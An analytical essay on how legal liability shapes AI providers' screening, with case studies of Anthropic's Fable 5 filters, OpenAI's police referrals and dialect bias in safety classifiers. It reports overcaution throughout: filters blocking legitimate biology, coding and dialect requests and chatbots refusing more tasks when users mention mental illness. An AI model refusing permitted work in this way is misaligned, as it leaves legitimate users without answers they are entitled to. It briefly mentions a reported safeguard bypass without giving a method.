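When this problem affects speech, lawyers call it *collateral censorship*, in which an intermediary, meaning a firm that carries other people's speech, suppresses some of it to avoid liability. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that intermediaries pose a special problem because they suppress more than the author would. Authors also censor themselves for fear of lawsuits, but changing defamation law or whatever else makes them afraid could remedy that. An author who has uncovered fraud at a company wants people to read about it and knows how good her evidence is. A message board's operator lacks her motive and knowledge, so it may delete her accurate report along with a malicious rumour.

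Wu uses this reasoning to defend immunity for intermediaries, but he would not give it to a firm that has the interests of an original speaker. A chatbot provider's interests differ from its users', even though it might seem like an original speaker because its model composes the replies. When a nurse asks about a poison, she needs the answer, while the provider only earns a fee. Treating the provider as the author might settle who is liable without making the provider any less likely to refuse her.

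Wu also rejects immunity when only the intermediary could sensibly have the duty. For example, an internet company that promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and fails to should be liable for breaking that promise. A duty to warn the police about a dangerous user seems to be of this kind, since it would make no sense to impose it on the attacker. On Wu's reasoning, immunity would therefore be the wrong response to the main negligence claim over Tumbler Ridge. A court would still have to deal with the danger of over-reporting when it decided how much care the duty requires.

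### What if the provider can check before it acts?

In practice, a provider can also investigate a request before allowing or blocking it, an option left out of the discussion so far. The law professor James Grimmelmann and the economist Pengfei Zhang include it in a model of online platforms published in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2023). Their platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, but can pay a fixed cost to find out for certain.

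Checking an item is worth the money only when there is significant doubt about whether it is harmful. The platform gains less than society does from keeping a harmless item up, so it removes some doubtful items without checking them, even when a check would be worthwhile for society.

With the earlier figures, this gap is large. Suppose a human review costs $8 and always gives the right answer. Clearing a legitimate request is worth $20 to society, so review is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of misuse is between about 1 in 250,000 and 60%. But the provider earns only $5 from a cleared request, so it never reviews one. If it is liable for all the harm, it blocks every request with a chance of misuse above 1 in 400,000.

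If a review costs $2, a provider that is liable for all the harm will review every case with a chance of misuse between about one in a million and 60%. It then clears almost all the legitimate users it would otherwise have blocked. Cheap and accurate review therefore strongly protects against wrongful flags. A second check by a language model can cost far less than $2, but accuracy is harder to achieve than low cost, especially when the reviewer has to judge a threat.

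Grimmelmann and Zhang use the model to compare several liability rules.

| Rule | When the platform pays | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity | Never | Too much or too little removal, depending on what is profitable |
| Strict liability | For all harm from what it carries | Too much removal |
| Actual knowledge | For items it knows are harmful | No extra reason to remove harmless items |
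| Liability on notice | For harmful items that someone has reported to it | Close to strict liability if people send notices without checking |
| Negligence | For harm from items above a set level of risk | Usually better than strict liability, but still too much removal |
| Conditional immunity | For all harm, but only if the total passes a limit | The same as negligence if the limit is right |

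Strict liability always leads to over-removal in their model because they assume that the platform pays for all the harm (λ = 1) but captures less than all the benefit (β < 1). They argue that β is below 1 because information spreads beyond the people who first receive it, and because users usually get more out of a service than the platform earns from them. They cite an estimate that Airbnb's hosts gained about $26 per room-night in 2014, which the company did not capture.

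Negligence does better because a provider that meets the standard owes no damages. If investigation were impossible and a court set the standard at exactly 1 in 100,000, the provider in the earlier example would allow everything below that level and block everything above it, which is the best outcome for society. When investigation is possible, even a perfectly chosen standard leads to some over-removal. The provider has no reason to block anything below the standard, but above it, the provider still weighs the cost of investigating against its own revenue, so it blocks some people it should have investigated.

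The actual-knowledge rule in the table has the advantage of giving a platform no reason to remove items it is unsure about, but the platform can avoid knowledge by not looking. In the 1990s, one New York court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post it didn't know about. Another held that Prodigy could be liable for such a post because it moderated its boards. A company could therefore reduce its liability by abandoning moderation. In Grimmelmann and Zhang's model, a platform facing that choice can earn more by carrying everything, including material it would otherwise have removed for commercial reasons. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services broad immunity for what their users post.

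AI providers could face a similar choice if the courts in the Tumbler Ridge cases treat an internal flag as proof of knowledge. So liability can push providers to screen too little or too much, depending on what triggers it.

### Why an unclear standard of care can lead to over-screening

The advantages of a negligence rule depend on providers knowing what counts as reasonable care. No court has yet said how an AI provider should screen for violence, so a provider has to guess what a jury will think. The provider then benefits from extra strictness because it reduces both the harm that gets through and the chance of having to pay for the harm that remains.

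Suppose that at the best threshold for society, the misuse a provider fails to catch causes $50 million of harm a year, and there is a 30% chance that a court will find its screening careless. The provider's expected liability is $15 million. A stricter threshold cuts that harm to $45 million and the chance of losing in court to 10%, so the expected liability falls to $4.5 million. If the stricter threshold also costs legitimate users $8 million, society loses $8 million to prevent $5 million of harm. But the provider saves $10.5 million, so it would choose the stricter threshold even if it bore the users' entire loss, and it would gain more if it bore only a quarter of that loss.

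Hindsight probably makes this worse. Warning signs look obvious to a jury that knows a conversation came before a murder and hasn't seen the thousands of similar conversations that came to nothing. A provider that expects juries to reason this way will screen more strictly than the law officially requires.

Uncertainty can also lead a provider to screen too little. If it thinks it will probably win in court whatever it does, perhaps because causation is hard to prove, it has less reason to take even ordinary care. Over-compliance is most likely when a modest amount of extra screening would greatly reduce the chance of losing.

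Conditional immunity makes mistakes especially expensive, because a firm that narrowly fails the condition loses all its protection. Grimmelmann and Zhang give the example of Cox, an internet company that lost its protection from copyright claims because it had not dealt properly with repeat infringers. It then faced damages of $1 billion, although an appeals court later vacated the award. A firm that can't tell exactly what the condition requires has good reason to exceed it by a wide margin.

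### The economic case against immunity

Kathryn Spier, an economist at Harvard Law School, and the law professor Rory Van Loo argue that platform immunity is economically unsound. A model by Spier and the economist Xinyu Hua, in *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2023), shows why it might be. In the model, a platform connects ordinary users with firms, some of which are harmful. Holding the firms liable is enough if they can pay for the harm they do. But if they are "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money to pay or are out of reach, a platform with no liability has no reason to spend money finding them, because it earns a fee from the harmful firms as well as the safe ones.

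This argument applies well to AI misuse. A mass shooter may be dead and a hacker may be abroad, and neither is likely to be able to compensate the victims. An attacker also pays the same subscription as anyone else, so only conscience, reputation and government pressure would push a provider with complete immunity to screen. Hua and Spier add that liability can help even when a platform can't identify the harmful firms, because the platform will raise its prices to cover the damages and some harmful firms will leave. For an AI provider, though, higher prices would also drive away honest users with little money.

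In the model, when the firms can pay very little, full liability leads the platform to spend too much on finding harmful ones, so the best rule makes it pay for only part of the harm. The platform overspends because it ignores what the harmful firms lose when it removes them. This reason differs from Hamdani's, and in the basic version of the model the platform never removes a safe firm by mistake.

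When Hua and Spier add false positives, they find that the best level of liability stays the same or goes up. This seems to contradict what Hamdani, Wu, and Grimmelmann and Zhang say about wrongful removals, but it follows from how the platform sets its price. When the harmful firms can pay very little, the platform charges the safe ones everything they gain from taking part. It therefore bears the whole loss when it wrongly removes one, so β is 1 for legitimate customers. This already makes the platform reluctant to remove safe firms, so liability is less likely to make it remove too many.

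The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the benefit a provider captures. Someone who uses an AI subscription to plan dinners pays the same as someone who uses it to run a business, and the business owner probably gains far more than the fee. Hamdani's assumption seems closer to the truth for customers like these, though it may be less accurate for a large corporate customer that negotiates its own price.

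Another paper by Hua and Spier, *Platform Safety* (2023, preliminary draft), compares strict liability with negligence. The two rules work equally well when users pay for the service, at least in the simplest version of the model. When the service is free and funded by advertising, strict liability works better because users know they will be compensated if something goes wrong, so more of them join. The users in that model are the victims, so the result might carry over to claims that a chatbot harmed the person using it. It offers little guidance on attacks on strangers, where the compensation goes to someone else and innocent users may lose access.

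The case for blanket immunity is stronger for some services than others. Grimmelmann and Zhang think it is most justified when the benefits to others are large, harmful material is hard to recognise, and that material is unprofitable. Chatbots probably meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful, because a man who plans an attack over several months can be a profitable subscriber until he acts. The economic objection to complete immunity is therefore convincing, but it doesn't justify making providers pay for all the harm they fail to prevent.

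### When does the bias disappear?

Better classifiers reduce the number of people harmed by a bad threshold, but they don't correct the threshold. In the example above, a provider that pays for all the harm wrongly blocks requests with a risk between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 100,000. If a better classifier showed that most of those requests were much safer, the provider would allow them. With perfect information, the provider would know which requests would lead to harm, and liability would give it no reason to block a legitimate one.

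For some requests, no improvement to the classifier would separate legitimate users from malicious ones, because a virologist and a terrorist may type the same question. To tell them apart, the provider would have to collect more information about everyone who asks it.

Competition discourages wrongful blocks when users can notice them and easily leave. Developers who build products on AI models can test several models on the same requests and switch if one refuses too often. The provider may then lose all of a customer's future business, not just one sale. Hamdani gives several reasons why this pressure is often weak. Customers choose a service mainly for its quality and price, and switching takes effort. A company known for lax monitoring also attracts wrongdoers, which raises its legal costs and eventually its prices. Competition can even lead to more wrongful blocks, because a provider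 that earns less from each request has less reason to risk answering it.

Competition probably does least to prevent mistaken bans and police reports. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on how often the company reports innocent people, because few people expect it to happen to them. When a provider makes such a mistake, it loses one customer, and others may never hear about it.

Users' willingness to pay removes the bias only if the provider can turn it into revenue. A drug company that values an answer at $10,000 might agree to pay much more for access, or to cover the provider's losses if its staff misuse the model. That would bring the provider's share of the benefit close to 1. A student may gain just as much from an answer but be unable to pay, so this solution works best for users with the most bargaining power.

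Lawmakers could instead reduce λ to match β. In the original example, a provider that paid for a quarter of the harm would choose the right threshold. Hamdani considers such scaled-down penalties, but thinks they work only when a company loses revenue on each item it blocks, as an auction site does when it charges a percentage of each sale. If β is zero, no level of liability works, because the provider will answer everything if λ is zero and block anything with the slightest risk otherwise. The right fraction would also differ between customers, and victims would have to bear the rest of their losses or recover them from someone else. Making providers pay for wrongful denials would instead raise their stake in legitimate use.

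## What have AI providers done under legal and political pressure?

Under pressure, AI providers have cut off whole groups of users, blocked more harmless requests and made it easier for staff to report someone to the police. Fear of damages doesn't explain all of these changes. Anthropic's largest shutdown followed a government order, and its near-total block on biology came from its own worry about biological weapons. OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referring people to the police before any Tumbler Ridge family sued.

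### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. The company had found that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone making a biological weapon help they could not get elsewhere. A filter that can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker takes many rounds of training and testing. Anthropic says waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it launched with a crude filter and refined it afterwards.

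The early launch benefited people who wanted Fable for other work, while biologists got little from it. They could still use the older models, so they lost nothing they already had. But a laboratory that paid for Fable got roughly the same results as from a cheaper model, at least in its main work.

Other users also gave something up, because Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic admits that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

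That statement came three days after the launch. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had bypassed one of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

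Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Americans lost access to Fable for almost three weeks, although the order did not apply to them. The foreigners it covered lost access because of their nationality, regardless of how they had used the model. Some of the work of identifying foreign users then fell to employers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out whether foreign staff could reach the models through office software, and to be ready to block or reroute those connections.

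Anthropic objected that the reported technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company wanted its product back, but many outsiders agreed with it. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, Techzine reports. One of them, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, says she was the only external expert to review the Amazon report. She thought it showed no real bypass.

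In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained instead that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Critics also accused the company of bringing the ban on itself by talking so much about danger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis which found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. If the critics are right, a provider that speaks frankly about what its models can do may draw stricter orders than one that keeps quiet.

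The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often.

By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier can't have prevented much harm. The company tested several other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and every one could reproduce the most worrying result in the report. An attacker blocked from using Fable could have used a cheaper model instead. Programmers put up with extra false positives mainly so that Anthropic could satisfy the government and relaunch the model. They may still have been better off, since the alternative was probably a longer shutdown.

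On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People who want help with lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most, and doctors and nurses can now use Fable for more clinical work.

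The size of the drop roughly shows how imprecise the first filter was. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If it catches about as much of it as the old one did, around 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved requests the company now considers safe to answer. The other 15 include questions from working virologists and drug designers, so attackers presumably sent very few of them.

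Those professionals are still waiting, and Anthropic concedes that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". This can hold back research like the work behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that Anthropic gives as an example. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A researcher doing similar work today would look to the classifier a lot like someone studying how to poison people. Anthropic intends to let such researchers in through trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted users capabilities that others are refused.

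### OpenAI's police referrals

OpenAI was looking for violent users well before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In January 2025 a man who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. OpenAI then created AutoInvestigator, an internal messaging channel that shows staff automated alerts about users who seem to be moving towards something frightening, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026).

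When the monitoring system flagged Van Rootselaar in June 2025, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided not to tell the police.

OpenAI explained that threshold in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the shooting. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She added that the company had already been changing its criteria and had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier. It no longer expected a dangerous user to mention a target, a means and a time. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the same account to the police.

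She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems for detecting violence.

The more flexible test can catch someone who is planning an attack but never tells a chatbot when or where. But a named target and a date are among the best signs that a person means it. Far more people talk about violence without giving those details, and nearly all of them are harmless. Unless reviewers have other good evidence, such as a pattern over many weeks, a larger share of their referrals will be wrong. OpenAI tries to gather such evidence by sending serious cases to a second, more detailed investigation with structured criteria, according to its April description of the process.

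OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 4 million weekly users, based on the 800 million that The Star mentions. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals.

OpenAI announced the figure on 30 October, along with its limits on discussing past mass attacks. The limits cover how the killers got their weapons and detailed comparisons of the harm they did, even when the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT will also be more cautious with anyone whose recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone.

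There is a reasonable case for blocking the facts of a famous massacre in ChatGPT, even though anyone can look them up. A chatbot can assemble scattered details into a single account and keep discussing them for months with a person who is becoming obsessed. But crime writers and worried parents can seem fixated too. If ChatGPT ends the chat automatically, it may do so before anyone at OpenAI has read it.

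### What happened to the people they reported

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. Over about two months, he had sent ChatGPT messages about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then killing himself. Police arrested him on 19 June because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th, according to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026).

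He was released on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, because the investigation had fallen behind. As of mid-September, prosecutors had not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and could not contact his son or the boy's mother. He denies intending to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. In Brazil, planning a crime is not normally an offence until the person starts to carry it out.

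This may not have been a false positive. Police found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances at his home, and the officer in charge says what they found corroborated everything OpenAI had sent. Many people would want a company to report messages like his even if there were a good chance he didn't mean them. But the case is weak evidence that referrals work, because nobody has established that there was a plot. It can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter, since the police arrested him in the second.

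His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. OpenAI did the same in the Florida case that ended in a guilty plea. ChatGPT's replies could show whether it had encouraged him or whether the conversation was a made-up story. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that specialists question the limits of such evidence and stress that conversations need to be read in full.

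A provider should also be surer before it reports anyone if a mistaken report can lead to a long detention. The earlier threshold of about 1 in 200 was based on a mistaken report costing an innocent person $10,000. If that person instead spends nearly two months in custody, a harm we might value at $100,000, the threshold should rise to about 1 in 20.

In April 2026, a French police tactical unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because all he had done was ask an AI questions. Doctors then hospitalised him against his will; he had a history of psychiatric problems. This account comes from a short Particle News summary, which credits the FBI with spotting the exchange and doesn't explain what part OpenAI played. The intervention may have helped the man if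 he was ill and might have hurt someone, but an armed raid on a psychiatric patient is dangerous.

The clearest candidate for a wrongful report involves Anthropic, which told San Francisco police about a user who had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told a reporter he was joking, and police neither detained nor charged him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. That article dates Anthropic's report to August 2026, while Common Dreams dates it to 2025.

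Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but refused to show them his messages, citing an internal policy. The American Prospect rightly criticises this combination. Withholding the messages protected some of the man's privacy, but Anthropic had already given the police his name and an alarming summary. If officers had been able to read the messages, they might have seen sooner that he was joking, or been more worried.

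Anthropic has filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an account of public records by Focal News, a small local outlet. Five of the reports concerned threats in conversations with Claude, and in some cases Anthropic identified the user even though its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. The company also reports threats against other people. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Florida deputies arrested a woman at home in October after Anthropic told them about a chat in which she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

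Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. Human reviewers have more context than a classifier, but the San Francisco case suggests they can still struggle to recognize a joke.

### A filter that flagged less

A provider can reduce its flags even under legal pressure. The law on child sexual abuse material is unusually strict for providers, and in November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier to detect it. Based on a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and still find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

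If the new tool finds the same abuse with 48% fewer flags, then almost none of the images it no longer flags were abusive, so at least about 48% of the older tool's flags in that test must have been wrong. A flag isn't a ban or a police report, and human reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes. But the older tool was a mature system for detecting one of the better-defined kinds of misuse, and identifying a future murderer is much harder for a classifier.

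Outside companies that tried the new classifier reported mixed results. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The invideo AI figure shows why a provider shouldn't close accounts based on a flag alone, though it doesn't measure precision, because a company may choose not to ban someone for a real violation.

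OpenAI also introduced a milder penalty. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abusive material, it will warn the user, delete the conversation, pause the account for 24 hours and point the user to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. For someone flagged by mistake, such as a social worker seeking advice on a case, a one-day pause is far better than account closure, though the deleted conversation might have contained work they needed.

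### Did fear of liability cause these changes?

Companies rarely admit to changing a policy for fear of being sued, so the best available evidence is the scope and timing of each change.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's more flexible referral criteria | Under way before 26 February | Unclear, but not the families' suits themselves |
| Fable's near-total block on biology | 9 June | Anthropic's own view of catastrophic risk |
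| Fable's shutdown | 12 June | Government order |
| Fable's stricter coding filter | 1 July | Political pressure |
| Fable's looser biology filter | 7 August | Better classifier and users' frustration |
| OpenAI's limits on discussing mass attacks | 30 October | Lawsuits, publicity and expert advice are all plausible |

Anthropic imposed the block on biology before the government's order and relaxed it two months later, although the law had not changed. That fits the company's explanation that it was worried about weapons and needed time to build a better filter. A company motivated by liability would be expected to focus on smaller harms, because liability is a weak incentive against harms as large as a pandemic. Some of Fable's other restrictions also have a commercial purpose. Fortune reports that Anthropic limits requests about building language models partly because its terms forbid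 customers from using Claude to create a competitor.

Liability to strangers is unlikely to explain most of the police reports that Focal News counted, because the people in danger worked for Anthropic. An employer who hears that a man with a rifle is targeting its chief executive will probably call the police regardless of the law on chatbots.

The case that liability drove the changes is strongest at OpenAI, whose changes concern shootings, but the dates complicate it. The first Tumbler Ridge family sued in March, after O'Leary's letter. OpenAI published its fuller account of the referral process on 28 April, a day before a post quoted in Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders* announced seven more suits. The suits therefore can't have caused the first change, though after the Las Vegas explosion in 2025 OpenAI could have anticipated that a victim of some future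 attack would sue.

OpenAI faced other pressures at the same time. Canadian ministers met the company two days before the letter and told it that no community should have to face such a tragedy. The press was covering the shooting heavily, and OpenAI's leaders later publicly apologised for failing to notify the authorities. Its staff had just learned that a person they had discussed reporting had killed eight people, and they may have wanted a lower threshold simply because they thought the old one was wrong.

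The September suits and the province's own claim gave OpenAI more reason to worry about damages, and the October limits followed within weeks. The limits address the families' complaint that ChatGPT went along with violent talk. But OpenAI says it worked with experts on mental health and violence prevention to develop the plan for ending chats, and it was also facing a great deal of bad publicity. A company that cared only about its reputation might have announced the same limits.

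Courts can sometimes order a provider to block a user. In April a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first heard of the problem, and she sued the next day. The order prevented OpenAI from restoring the account, but the company had already suspended it in response to a complaint.

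Figures on bans and appeals could help show how much difference legal pressure makes if providers broke them down by reason and month. We could then see, for example, whether wrongful bans for violence rose after the suits while those for spam stayed level. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals that combine all reasons. OpenAI says it reviews appeals but gives no numbers in its account of the process. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months but has not committed to including account bans, referrals by country or error rates. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, a period that starts after OpenAI relaxed its referral criteria. Unless the company adds older figures, readers will have none from before the change for comparison.

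## Do AI filters make more mistakes about some languages, dialects and disabilities?

Some filters do, either by flagging harmless text or by missing harmful text. One filter wrongly flagged nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in Standard American English, and some AI models refused more harmless tasks when the user mentioned a mental health condition. In languages with little training text, missed harm is better documented than false flags. Outsiders can't test the classifiers that lead to bans and police reports, so most of this evidence comes from other systems used as stand-ins.

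### How a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in blocks

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score, and within each group of users the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred at 0 for group A and at 0.5 for group B, because the classifier gives slightly higher scores to something about the way group B writes. The provider blocks every request that scores above a single threshold.

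| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked in A | Harmless requests blocked in B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points | 2.4 |

The two groups' scores overlap a great deal, and nearly a third of A's harmless requests score higher than B's average. But the filter flags only the highest-scoring requests, so a small shift in a group's scores makes a big difference to the share of its harmless requests that are flagged.

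If fear of lawsuits leads the provider to lower the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5, the filter blocks about 44 more of every 1,000 harmless requests from group A and about 92 more from group B. The gap between the groups' false positive rates doubles in percentage points, but the ratio falls, so the provider could truthfully report that its filter had become more equal in relative terms. The counts are a better guide to who bears the burden, since each extra block leaves someone without an answer.

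Several things could raise B's scores. A classifier that has seen few harmless messages in a dialect may learn to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign. Reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training, can also favour standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language than on mainstream English.

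Translation is another possible cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) says that recent multilingual filters were trained largely on machine translations of English examples. Such filters may work better on translated text than on text people write themselves. Filters can also mistake a word for a group of people for a sign of abuse. For example, if the abusive messages in the training data often mention gay people, the classifier may learn to associate the word "gay" with abuse.

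Unusual phrasing may have a similar effect, because people who try to get past a filter also write oddly. A provider might also use signals outside the text, such as whether a user hides their location with a VPN. Treating that as a warning sign would raise the scores of people who use VPNs to escape government censorship.

### Why a filter can't be equal in every way

Even a filter without these flaws can't treat two groups equally in every respect if misuse is more common in one of them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, in work on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Her result follows from the formula for precision. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false positive rate *f*, the formula rearranges to

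*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision

If two groups have the same catch rate and the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores. Suppose the scores are accurate for both groups, so that a score of 1 in 1,000 means a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse in each. Then the two groups can't have the same average score among harmless users and also the same average score among misusers, unless misuse is equally common in both groups or the scores predict it perfectly.

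Suppose one AI user in a million is a misuser in group A, and ten in a million in group B. The filter from the first worked example, with its 0.1% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 0.1% in A and 1% in B. To make precision equal without catching fewer misusers, the provider would have to flag harmless members of B ten times as often as harmless members of A. Either way, at least 99% of the people flagged would be innocent, so equal precision would do little for them. Where misuse is this rare, equal false positive rates seem a better goal.

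The proofs don't justify a gap between dialects in a controlled test. When researchers reword a request, the chance that it is harmful stays the same, so a filter that flags one version more often is reacting to the wording.

### Dialects of English

Researchers first documented dialect bias in filters for hate speech on social media. For AI products, the most detailed test covers filters that check prompts for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts, each from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. They tested three text filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, which is a real product, and NSFW-T and LatentGuard, which are publicly available but only stand in for a large provider's own filters.

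| Variety of English | NSFW-T's false positive rate | OpenAI's false positive rate | OpenAI's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.21% | 30.0% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.21% | 28.2% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 0.09% | 26.9% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.25% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.17% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.17% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T performed much worse on some dialects than others. In one example, a description of a laptop on an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American Vernacular English, above the filter's cut-off of 0.5. But the filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English.

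Kim and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar spelling alone could explain the results. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the text differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a separate model. The typos barely affected NSFW-T's false positive rate, so the filter was probably reacting to particular features of the dialects.

OpenAI's filter showed no significant gap in false positives, which is the most reassuring result here because developers use this filter. However, a rate of 0.21% on 2,400 prompts is only five false positives, so the test could easily miss a dialect with twice that rate. If a provider screened 100 million messages in that dialect, it would wrongly flag about 200,000 more of them than at the lower rate. The filter's clearest failure was that it caught significantly fewer harmful prompts in every variety except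 Indian English.

A language model wrote the test's dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, which is an important weakness. A model may exaggerate a dialect's most recognisable features, so a real speaker's prompt might score closer to the standard one.

The cause may be fairly easy to fix. When Kim and colleagues trained their own copies of NSFW-T's underlying model on standard English alone, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference fell below 0.2 points. Real speech varies more than one model's imitation of it, so a provider would probably need more examples. Still, finding a few thousand harmless messages in each dialect seems cheap for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

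### Languages where filters both miss harm and block too much

Sabadin and colleagues tested five publicly available systems in eleven languages, using messages that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult. Some quoted hateful remarks in order to condemn them, and others mentioned minorities in a neutral or friendly way. The hateful messages contained no slurs or swearing, so the systems could not rely on those words to detect them.

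Three of the systems are guard models, which developers use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The table gives results for the two larger ones, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, in five of the languages. The Hindi messages were written in Latin letters, which is how many people type Hindi.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless messages flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful messages missed | PolyGuard: harmless messages flagged | PolyGuard: hateful messages missed |
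|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models had their lowest false positive rate on Hindi messages, mostly because they flagged so few of them. They could hardly tell hateful Hindi messages from harmless ones. Given one of each, either model would score the hateful message higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who counted only false positives would wrongly conclude that the models treated Hindi speakers best.

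PolyGuard's results show that Arabic speakers face both kinds of error. PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hateful messages in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

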